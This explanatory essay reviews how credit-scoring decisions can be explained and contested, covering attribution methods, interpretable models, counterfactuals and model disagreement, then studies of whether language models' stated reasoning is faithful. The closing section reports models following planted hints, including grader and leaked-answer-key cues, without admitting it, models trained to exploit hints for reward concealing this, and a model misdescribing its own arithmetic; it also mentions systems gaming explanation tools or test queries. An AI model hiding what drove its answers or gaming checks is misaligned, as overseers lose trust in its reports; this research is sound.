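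The proof generalises the example. Linearity lets Bilodeau and colleagues consider one feature at a time. By completeness, that feature's attribution is the applicant's score minus the baseline average. They fix the model's behaviour near the applicant and change its slope further away until the average gives whatever attribution they want. A model that rises near the applicant and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution.

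This result shows that an attribution alone can't rule out a model that behaves in the opposite way. To do that, the overseer has to know something else about the model. The result doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about most real models.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The usual attribution methods all describe a linear model correctly, but they can fail on other simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues considered one-feature formulas of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under the conditions they set, a complete and linear attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the formulas.

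The slope of the score at the customer's own values reliably predicts the effect of very small changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can get even these effects wrong because they also depend on baseline customers whose values are far from hers. The slope predicts the effect of larger changes poorly. Under Model B, for example, the customer's score gets worse if she cuts her credit use slightly, but improves to 0.5 if she cuts it to 30%.

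Anyone who can run the model can also test a feature directly by changing it and looking at the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many queries it takes to find out whether a model responds to a set of features at all. For ten features that may each move by 5%, and a response of at least 1%, about 20,000 queries would detect the response more than 90% of the time and never report one that isn't there. This assumes a limit on how fast the score can change. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that move together, but by the same formula a single feature needs only about five. An overseer who wants to know how the network treats late payments should therefore test its response to them directly instead of inferring it from an attribution.

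The theorem does not establish how well attributions perform on typical networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and three were collections of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset. For individual features, they asked whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. To find the right answers, they ran the network on 20 altered copies of each example.

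SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME and other methods based on local slopes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on image data. The networks were small, and the questions concerned changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, so these results don't show that attributions are useless for other questions.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to other kinds of model in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They count an explanation as informative only if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases more than the score alone does. They prove that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size but informative about shallow ones. Slopes are similarly uninformative about smooth functions in general, but informative about functions that can't change or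 bend too sharply. A lender could therefore make an attribution more useful by also proving a limit on how complex its model is or how abruptly its output can change.

### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give different reasons for the same decision. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median correlation between the methods' feature rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The review also points out that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so their results need not match. For Model B, LIME would correctly give a negative number because the score falls near the customer, and SHAP would correctly give 0.2 because her score is above average.

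*XALIGN* (2026), which compares LIME with two versions of SHAP on data including German credit records, suggests treating agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is robust. This is reasonable when the methods can fail in different ways. But Bilodeau and colleagues' construction makes every complete and linear method fail at once, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, so an overseer learns little when those two agree.

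Even a single method can give unstable results. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested what happens when a data engineer sorts people's ages into brackets before passing them to an unchanged model. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But depending on the test, between 45% and 94% kept the same predicted class while their SHAP attributions changed greatly. LIME was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when the researchers ran it again on the same case.

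Retraining can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models of different types that make the same predictions but get different SHAP attributions. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking can reflect the model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In a credit model, for example, income and debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so which one ranks first may depend on the random numbers used in training.

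Their theorem concerns each feature's average importance across all applicants, so it doesn't show that the reasons for an individual refusal would flip as often. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order is unclear. The average gives a stable account of what such models generally rely on, but the applicant's refusal came from one model, whose reasons may differ from the average.

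### Explanations that the provider controls

A lender can influence an attribution without changing the model. Suppose the lender in the Shapley example would rather not mention late payments. It could compare the applicant with a customer who had low debts and one late payment, and whose score was 0.12. SHAP would then attribute the whole 0.16 difference to her debts and nothing to the late payment. The arithmetic would be correct, but the applicant would have no way of knowing that another baseline would give a different result. An overseer should therefore require the lender to choose its method and baseline before it sees the cases, and to disclose both.

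LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial applicants, some of whom have combinations of facts that no real person would have. A dishonest provider could exploit this by building a model that gives harmless-looking results for those applicants and behaves differently on real applications. Günther and colleagues cite several studies since 2020 in which researchers fooled explanation tools, one from 2024 on developing models whose explanations always look harmless, and work showing that explanations are hard to audit afterwards. A refused applicant is in the weakest position, since she has only one score and one explanation and can't run the model. An overseer with access to the deployed model can at least resubmit real applications with one fact changed and compare the results with what the lender told people.

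### FinRegLab's tests on refused applicants

Explanation tools could still work well enough on actual credit models, even without a guarantee. The best public evidence comes from FinRegLab, a non-profit that studies financial technology, which published its results in April 2022 and updated them in 2023. For that study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) trained models on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. They selected 3,000 people who would have been refused a credit card because a model predicted a chance of default above 10%. Five companies and four open-source tools then identified four features behind each refusal, the number lenders typically give.

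Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and Spiess devised two indirect tests. In the first, they looked up other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four features. If those features drove the refusal, the model should have refused most of the other applicants too. In the second, they changed the four features, where possible in the applicant's favour, and counted how many refusals became approvals. The complex models were a set of boosted decision trees and a neural network, each with hundreds of features.

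| Source of the four features | Complex models: matching applicants approved | Complex models: refusals overturned | Logistic regression: matching applicants approved | Logistic regression: refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP did clearly better than random choice, and LIME did hardly any better. SHAP did worse when a tool ranked features by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign. This is unsurprising, because such a ranking can list a fact that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her.

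These results do not necessarily contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, who found LIME better than SHAP on some tables, because the two studies measured different things. Bilodeau and colleagues measured how the output responds to modest changes in one feature. The matching test measures which features set refused applicants apart from others, which is closer to what SHAP measures with its baseline. A lender could reasonably use SHAP to say where an applicant compares badly with other customers, but should use direct queries to say what would happen if she changed something.

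The tests also show that a list of four reasons leaves out a lot. Even with the best-performing type of tool, changing all four features left about 87% of the complex models' refusals in place. Some of those applicants were far above the threshold, but Blattner and Spiess also point out that no four features can have much effect when a model spreads its weight over hundreds. When they asked for realistic ways for each applicant to win approval within a year, the suggestions for the regression averaged eight changes and worked for 80% of people, compared with 137 changes and 27% for the neural network.

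Applicants might also get different reasons depending on which company's software the lender bought. For the complex models, pairs of the better SHAP tools agreed on an average of 1.8 out of four features, and pairs of LIME tools agreed on 0.3. Agreement between the SHAP tools rose to about 2.3 after Blattner and Spiess grouped similar features, such as different measures of missed payments. Some of the disagreement was therefore about details that a refusal letter would omit.

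Applicants who match on the four features may share many other characteristics, so the matching test can't prove that the model used the features a tool named. The tools have also changed since 2023. However, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) supports the more favourable results. It turned explanations back into predictions and found them nearly as accurate as the original model's. This is good evidence about explanations across many cases but weaker evidence about any single one. During development, the researchers found that reading the wrong field of LIME's output reversed the direction of every explanation. They now test for this error with a model whose behaviour they know, and lenders could do the same.

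### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use models they can read. She made this argument in 2019, and Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why she expects it to cost little accuracy:

1. In many high-stakes problems the outcome is noisy, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes.
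2. Noise limits how accurate any model can be, so many different models end up about equally good. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect.
3. Simple functions can often closely approximate complex ones, so a large set of good models probably contains some simple ones.
4. A developer who searches properly can therefore usually find a readable model that is about as accurate as a black box.

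Rudin's simple models include linear regressions, decision trees small enough to fit on an index card, and generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each feature. If Model B were part of a GAM, the overseer could see the curve for credit use turn down at 60% and would not need an attribution.

Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from messy records, and found that complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because engineers could read the regression, their comments helped her team correct the data, which made the predictions more accurate.

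The third step of the argument is the most open to challenge, since a particular dataset may not have an accurate simple model. The neural network's lead over logistic regression in Alcarva's comparison doesn't refute her, because she considers linear models too simple for many problems. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* offers a fairer comparison, in which a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM reached 0.900. The GAM did slightly worse, but the paper says this doesn't settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions.

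Readable rules can lose accuracy mainly on particular cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compares such rules with boosted decision trees for decisions about donated kidneys. The rules did about as well on the clearest cases, and most of their extra errors came from the less certain ones. A lender who finds the same pattern could use readable rules for most applicants and treat the rest more carefully.

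Critics also point to the work of building an interpretable model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) observes that matching a black box's accuracy with a readable model takes considerable specialist knowledge, so organisations that want interpretability may need more labour rather than having to accept lower accuracy. The extra work is a weak excuse for a large bank to use a black box, but a better one for a small charity. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the existence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as contentious.

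Rudin's argument is stronger for ordinary loan applications. Repayment is noisy, and a lender already has the data to train a good GAM and report how much accuracy it would lose by using one. An overseer should ask for that figure before accepting that the lender needs a black box. The loss is harder to predict for a network like Nubank's, which also predicts a noisy outcome but works from raw transactions that resemble text more than a table of facts.

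Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate vision and language, where the right answer is usually much less noisy. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that this leaves a large gap in her advice, since nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. He proposes that a language model extract the facts from, say, a benefit claim and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts have specified in advance. The network would do the reasoning, and a claimant could dispute any part of it. Leonelli acknowledges that translating ordinary language into the network's variables is an unsolved problem. If the language model recorded a woman on maternity leave as unemployed, the readable network would reason correctly from a false premise.

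## What it takes to show that a particular decision was wrong

A refused applicant usually has no say in what kind of model the lender uses. She can only dispute her own refusal, and for that she needs evidence. Many researchers have hoped she could get it from a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one to everyone subject to an automated decision. In their example, a lender tells a customer that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 a year, and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. The lender can say this without revealing how its model works, and the EU's Court of Justice has hinted that such information may be enough to satisfy the law.

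To find a counterfactual, software holds the model fixed and searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − t)² + Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here f is the model's score and t is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalises missing that score, and the software raises λ until the result is close enough. The second term adds up the changes to her features xₖ, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people typically differ on that feature. A change therefore counts for less where people vary widely. Minimising this sum tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

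### Accepting a decision or disputing it

One refusal can have many counterfactuals. Under the lender's original regression, any one of three changes would have lowered the applicant's risk of default from 28% to below the 20% threshold: debts that took 30% of her income instead of 45%, no late payments, or five years of history instead of two.

If she accepts the refusal, she will want to know what to do before she applies again, such as paying down her debts, which is called recourse. If she thinks the refusal was wrong, she will want to show that and have the lender reverse it, and contestability is the possibility of doing so. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as a way to change a future decision and contestability as a way to change a past one. They point out that the two tend to need different counterfactuals,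 because recourse has to concern things the applicant can change, whereas a complaint of discrimination concerns things like race and age, which she can't.

A lender that gives only the smallest change may therefore leave out what she needs to know. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores. They then looked for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. These counterfactuals included being White for Black students but mentioned only test scores for White students, even though the same network had made all the predictions. So a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that doesn't change race doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

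### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out what a successful challenge has to show, starting from the decision-maker's own principles. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so by its own standard it makes a mistake when it refuses someone who would have repaid. But the bank can't see the future, and by setting a threshold it accepts some mistakes of this kind. It can also make a different mistake by misjudging the risk that an applicant won't repay.

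Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. Her true features are x, the true share of people with those features who repay is p(x), and the lender approves people whose chance of repaying is above τ. Writing 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, Freiesleben and colleagues compare three decisions:

- the decision that matches the truth about her: d* = y
- the decision that her features warrant: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and otherwise 0
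- the decision she got: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and otherwise 0

In the last line, p̂ is the lender's model and x̃ is what the lender has on file about her. Either could be wrong. The lender's refusal is normatively contestable if it differs from d*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x).

The lender accepts at most a 20% risk of default, so τ is 0.80, and its model gives the applicant a 72% chance of repaying. If 85% of people with her features actually repay, the refusal is epistemically contestable, even if she is one of the 15% who would default. If the true figure is 72%, her features warrant the refusal. The refusal would still be normatively contestable if she is one of the 72% who would have repaid, though she would struggle to prove that she is.

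The epistemic standard is useful to an overseer because a lender can reasonably be expected to meet it, whereas no lender could be right about every applicant. But it concerns only the result. A network that relied on the applicant's neighbourhood might still reach the decision that her features warrant, so a refusal can meet the standard and still serve an excluded purpose.

Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker findings about the model's treatment of people whose features are very close to hers:

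| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the person | Overlooked facts |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision isn't what the person's true features warrant | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes an unwarranted decision somewhere close to the person's case | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that clashes with a correct intuition |
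| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off somewhere close to the person's case, perhaps without affecting any decision | A LIME weight that clashes with a correct intuition |

Only normative and epistemic contestability are grounds for reversing the refusal.

### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find a model's mistakes by comparing explanations with their own intuitions. For example, a decision tree that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on German credit data refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Most people would think that asking for slightly more can't make anyone a better risk.

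Suppose the applicant's intuition that two almost identical people should get the same decision is correct for her and her counterfactual. If the model refuses one and approves the other, it must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove this with an invented lender that uses a single feature, x, between 0 and 1. The true chance that someone repays equals x, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. Its model badly misjudges that chance, estimating it as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

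| | x | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Warranted decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Her counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |

(They put the counterfactual at 0.25, but the model's estimate there is exactly 0.5, so the counterfactual has to be slightly above 0.25 for the example to work.) The applicant complains that the lender would have approved someone almost identical to her. She is right that the lender should treat them alike, but it should have refused both.

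Freiesleben and colleagues call such errors a very weak signal, because most models are wrong somewhere. This seems too dismissive of counterfactuals. If the intuition is correct, the error is either in her decision or in the one it is compared with, which is a good reason to look at her case again. It is harder to know whether the intuition is correct, because any threshold separates some people who barely differ, and a search for the smallest change that flips a decision will find exactly those pairs.

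LIME, which fits a linear formula to the model's scores near the applicant, supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose it gives income a negative weight, although a higher income should never lower someone's estimated chance of repaying. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model's estimates must then be wrong somewhere nearby, provided that the altered applications all stay close to hers, their features vary independently, and the formula fits well enough. It fits well enough if its average squared error is smaller than the variance of the income term:

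E[(g(x) − p̂(x))²] < Var(wₖxₖ)

Here g is LIME's formula and wₖ is the weight on income. The wrong estimates needn't lead to wrong decisions. At x = 0.6, the invented lender's model estimates a 0.8 chance of repaying, and its estimates fall as x increases, when they should rise. Yet the lender should approve everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7, and it does.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes another method, which gives a rule instead of weights. The rule, called an anchor, is a set of conditions that the applicant meets and that nearly guarantee the decision. The software keeps those conditions fixed, varies everything else, and measures how often the decision stays the same. This share is the anchor's precision, and the paper required at least 95%. Among the rules that qualify, the software looks for the one that applies to the most altered applications. For a model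 of loans on the Lending Club website, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less, which was enough on its own for the model to predict a bad loan.

An anchor can also conflict with what people consider a good reason. Suppose the model refuses 95% of altered applications for loans longer than 31 months, while the applicant correctly believes that the lender should approve everyone with substantial savings. If more than 5% of all the altered applications combine a long loan with substantial savings, the model must have wrongly refused at least one of them. If the applicant has substantial savings herself, her rule is enough to show that refusing her was wrong, without the anchor. If she doesn't, as in Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, the anchor reveals a mistake about other people.

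### When equally good models disagree

A lender could have trained many other models with the same overall accuracy, for example by starting the training from different random numbers. Such models can disagree about the same person, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) named predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two competing models that put the same person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. A lender with a 20% threshold would approve this person under the first model and refuse them under the second.

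Freiesleben and colleagues think this disagreement can be grounds for overturning a decision. If the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model to the others, it has no good reason to prefer that model's verdict either. They prove that

P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{ P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0) }

The chance that a randomly chosen model makes an unwarranted decision about the applicant is at least the share of models in the minority. Suppose the lender trains 20 equally good models, and 13 refuse her while 7 approve her. If her features warrant approval, 65% of the models are wrong about her, and if they warrant refusal, 35% are. One of these must be true, so the estimated lower bound on that chance is 35%.

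The proof assumes that her data are correct and that the lender's own model was a random draw from the process that produced the others. To estimate the bound fairly, the lender also has to draw the other models independently and without looking at her case. Even then, 20 models give only a rough estimate. If 20% of all possible models would approve her, about 9% of samples of 20 models would still contain seven or more that approve her.

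If the lender repeated its procedure with new models, it would give her an unwarranted decision at least 35% of the time. This doesn't mean that her refusal has at least a 35% chance of being wrong, because the bound doesn't show whether refusal or approval is the unwarranted decision. If her features warrant a refusal, the 7 models that approve her are wrong and her refusal was correct. The disagreement therefore shows that the lender's choice of model could easily have changed the outcome, which is a strong reason for a person to reconsider the case but a weaker reason to approve the loan automatically.

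Agreement among models proves even less. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that multiplicity measures whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. If a hospital wanted to know patients' medical needs but trained 20 models to predict their costs, all 20 might agree about a patient and still be wrong about what that patient needs.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) want providers to measure how much their models disagree about each person and to share the results with the organisations that use the system. Those organisations could then ask staff to examine the cases where the models disagree. The method works with any type of model because the provider only has to retrain it, but retraining a network as large as Nubank's many times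 would be expensive.

The disagreement isn't always severe. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Using records of about 17,500 releases, Singh and Castillo trained many alternative models of similar accuracy. They measured agreement by self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen models make the same prediction about a person, so 1 means complete agreement. For the loan applicant, it would be 0.65² + 0.35², or about 0.55. They proved how low average self-consistency could go for any set of models, and their own models averaged substantially higher. But these were simple scoring systems with whole-number weights, so deep networks might disagree more.

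Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. This is a reasonable way to give people the benefit of the doubt, but a lender that copied it would approve an applicant even if only 1 of its 20 models did. It would also approve more people every time it added a model, and so would take on more risk than its threshold implies.

A lender could instead adjust its models until their predictions agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes corrections that use validation data and trade some accuracy for less disagreement. An overseer should ask to see how much the models disagreed before any adjustment, since their agreement afterwards is partly a result of the lender's changes.

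### Wrong data and what-if access

A refusal is easier to prove wrong when the lender got a fact wrong. Suppose the applicant never paid late, and the lender confused her with somebody with the same name. Without the late payment, the deep network in the earlier example would have scored her at 0.14 instead of 0.28, and she would have got the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision is epistemically contestable if the person can prove what her true data are, the model gives a different decision for those data, and the model makes the decisions that people's features warrant. The last condition is strong, but a lender that denied it would cast doubt on the model it uses for everyone else.

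To make this argument, the applicant needs to see the data the lender used. She also needs what-if access, meaning she can submit a limited number of altered applications and see how the model scores them.

Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals could help people find mistakes in their data. A customer who learns that her income decided the outcome can check that figure first instead of going through everything the lender holds. Huang and Grote think this is inefficient, because mistakes are fairly random and the counterfactual she receives may concern a figure that is correct. They would rather the lender asked her to confirm her record. This is clearly better when the record has a few dozen entries. When a model reads thousands of transactions, a customer could easily miss the mistake that matters, and a counterfactual might direct her to it.

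Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a legal right to what-if access, under which a company would have to let people run up to 50 queries each on the same version of the model that decided their case. People would choose which inputs to change, whereas a company that writes the counterfactuals can pick the ones that suit it. In Stewart's example, an AI hiring tool gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the cutoff of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. This wouldn't reverse the decision automatically, but she could appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference.

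Stewart also reviewed 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people who didn't succeeded in 1 of 11. Where people had evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to their success rate. Stewart acknowledges that this doesn't show that evidence causes people to win, because lawyers tend to take strong cases and people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. One person also classified all the cases. A company could also detect test queries and answer them differently from real applications, so Stewart wants regulators to run their own unannounced tests.

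### Facts that the model never considered

A refusal can be wrong even if the model is as good as possible and all the data are correct, because the model considers only certain features. Suppose a school's software accuses a student of cheating on an essay, and she produces her handwritten notes and a series of drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. If X is the set of features that the model uses and E is the new information, E overrules the decision when

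d(x) ≠ d(x, e)

That is, her original features warrant one decision, and those features together with the new facts warrant another.

They support this with a theorem that the best possible model based on X and E makes no more wrong decisions, on average, than the best one based on X alone. If "wrong" means a simple count of errors, this holds in general only when the threshold is 0.5. Suppose a lender with a threshold of 0.80 approves a group of applicants, 82% of whom repay, so 18% of its decisions are wrong. New information then splits the group into two halves with repayment rates of 78% and 86%. The lender now refuses the first half, most of whom would have repaid, and the share of wrong decisions rises to 46%. It still earns more than before, because a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns. In general, free additional information can't make a decision-maker worse off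 on average if it uses the information well and weighs each error by the loss it causes. That is still a good reason for a lender to consider what an applicant tells it.

In practice, the lender has no model that includes the new facts. An applicant who has just signed a contract for a better-paid job has to argue that it raises her chance of repaying from 72% to more than 80%, and the two sides will probably negotiate. She is in a weaker position than the student, whose drafts are evidence about something that has already happened. Freiesleben and colleagues also mention a borrower who looks certain to default and then wins the lottery. Refusing him a loan would be wrong in his case, but no evidence available at the time could have shown it.

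### Evidence that is enough for a review

Huang and Grote agree with Freiesleben and colleagues that counterfactual explanations alone aren't enough for people who want to contest a decision, and both papers recommend letting people query the model themselves. But Huang and Grote require less of the evidence. They adopt a triggering standard, which evidence meets if it justifies a review, rather than an overturn standard, which would require it to justify reversing the decision. By the triggering standard, the German applicant could probably demand a review by pointing out that the tree would have approved a slightly larger loan.

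Huang and Grote also give explanations a larger role in cases of discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have been offered an interview if he had been White, they think this alone may entitle him to demand that the employer revoke the decision, even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got him the interview. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside because researchers on fairness already discuss it widely. For an overseer who has to enforce excluded purposes, this omission is a serious gap, which Huang and Grote's approach partly fills.

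Huang and Grote discuss the practical limits of their approach. A model might favour White men without favouring White people or men in general, so a thorough check has to cover combinations of characteristics. Six yes-or-no characteristics give 63 possible combinations of changes, too many for Stewart to test with 50 queries. Unlimited queries, however, could let people reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Many people also won't know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who understand the model and the law.

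Another of their examples depends on specialist knowledge. A hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his vegan diet, presumably because vegans often get too little iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, his diagnosis is the overruling evidence, and the counterfactual only helped him see that it was relevant. But thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and tiredness, so the prediction may be correct even though his diet is a bad reason for it. He has a good case for a review, but the review might confirm the prediction.

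### Taking the decision-maker's aim as given

Freiesleben and colleagues hold decision-makers to the principles they have committed to, whether or not those principles are morally right. A student can use their framework to argue that she didn't use AI in an exam, but not that schools should allow it. The applicant can argue that the lender misjudged her risk, but not that a 20% limit is too strict. Huang and Grote likewise treat whether an organisation should use a model at all as a separate matter of justification. They let people object to features that the law or other outside norms forbid, so the decision-maker's aim isn't their only standard. But neither framework lets someone overturn a decision by showing that the aim itself is bad.

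Both frameworks therefore test whether a decision complies with a purpose, not whether the purpose has merit. If a hospital leaves a very sick patient out of a care programme that it says is for the sickest, she can use her medical records to show that the decision was wrong. The same records won't help her if the hospital said the programme is for the most expensive patients.

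## What a language model's stated reasons and internal workings reveal

People who dispute a score have to work out how the model treated their data without seeing inside it. Language models seem to make this easier, because anyone can ask one for its reasons and get a reply in plain English. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring network with a language model that reads each application and the loan officer's notes, then recommends a decision. The model recommends refusing the applicant and writes that her debts take up too much of her income. If that statement accurately describes how the model reached its recommendation, she knows why the lender refused her.

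A language model writes its stated reasons the same way it writes everything else. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. When someone asks for reasons after the answer, the model produces text that suits the question and the answer, but nothing in this process guarantees that the text matches the calculation behind the answer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Their model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, correctly added 36 and 59. When they asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, as children learn to do at school. Inside the network, they found two parallel calculations, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit.

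A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, may be more faithful than an explanation written afterward. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the application stays in the input too, so the answer can also depend on something in it that the reasoning never mentions. Companies also often train models on whether the final answer is good, which rewards useful reasoning whether or not it is complete.

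### Planting a hint that changes the answer

Normally nobody knows what caused a model's answer, so its stated reasoning can't be compared with the real cause. Researchers therefore supply a cause themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint.

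In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether models mention, in their stated reasoning, the cues that influence their answers. For instance, they attributed an answer to an authority, or arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the answers followed a pattern. The models followed these cues but left them out of their reasoning, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models further trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

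Young ran a larger test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects, and picked a wrong answer to each at random. Five written hints pointed to that answer:

- **Consistency:** the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation.
- **Sycophancy:** a Stanford professor believed it was right.
- **Metadata:** tags attached to the question listed it as the answer key.
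- **Grader:** an automated grading system expected it.
- **Unethical:** someone had found it through unauthorised access to the answer key.

A sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and it rarely changed the model's answer. The written hints switched the model's answer to the hinted one in about a third of runs, or 10,276 cases. Young then measured acknowledgment in two ways. First, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. Second, software searched for telltale words, and a panel of three other models judged the cases where it found none.

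| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor. A word search counts reasoning as faithful if it mentions him, even if the model then argues for the answer on other grounds. Under the stricter judge, faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) and had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in the Anthropic study. Young thinks his more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model explain the gap. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the reader knows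 which hints and judge produced it.

A word search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An applicant who received only the model's final letter could therefore miss an influence that appears only in the reasoning. A regulator should ask the lender to keep the reasoning text as well.

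The test could make models look worse than they are. Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's answer for no particular reason, and some of the altered answers will match the hint by chance. Repeating the questions with irrelevant text of the same length in place of the hint would show how often this happens. The test also covers only influences that the researcher thought to plant.

### Cues in the user's files

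A lender's model would rarely encounter a planted answer key, but it might well encounter signs of the answer the loan officer wants. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the location of such a cue affects what the model's reasoning discloses. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt also contains evidence of the user's politics.

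Gema and colleagues varied where the evidence of the user's views appeared and how explicit it was. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a file that a software tool had returned. It was either an explicit summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without this evidence, so that they wouldn't mistake the model's usual opinion for an attempt to please the user.

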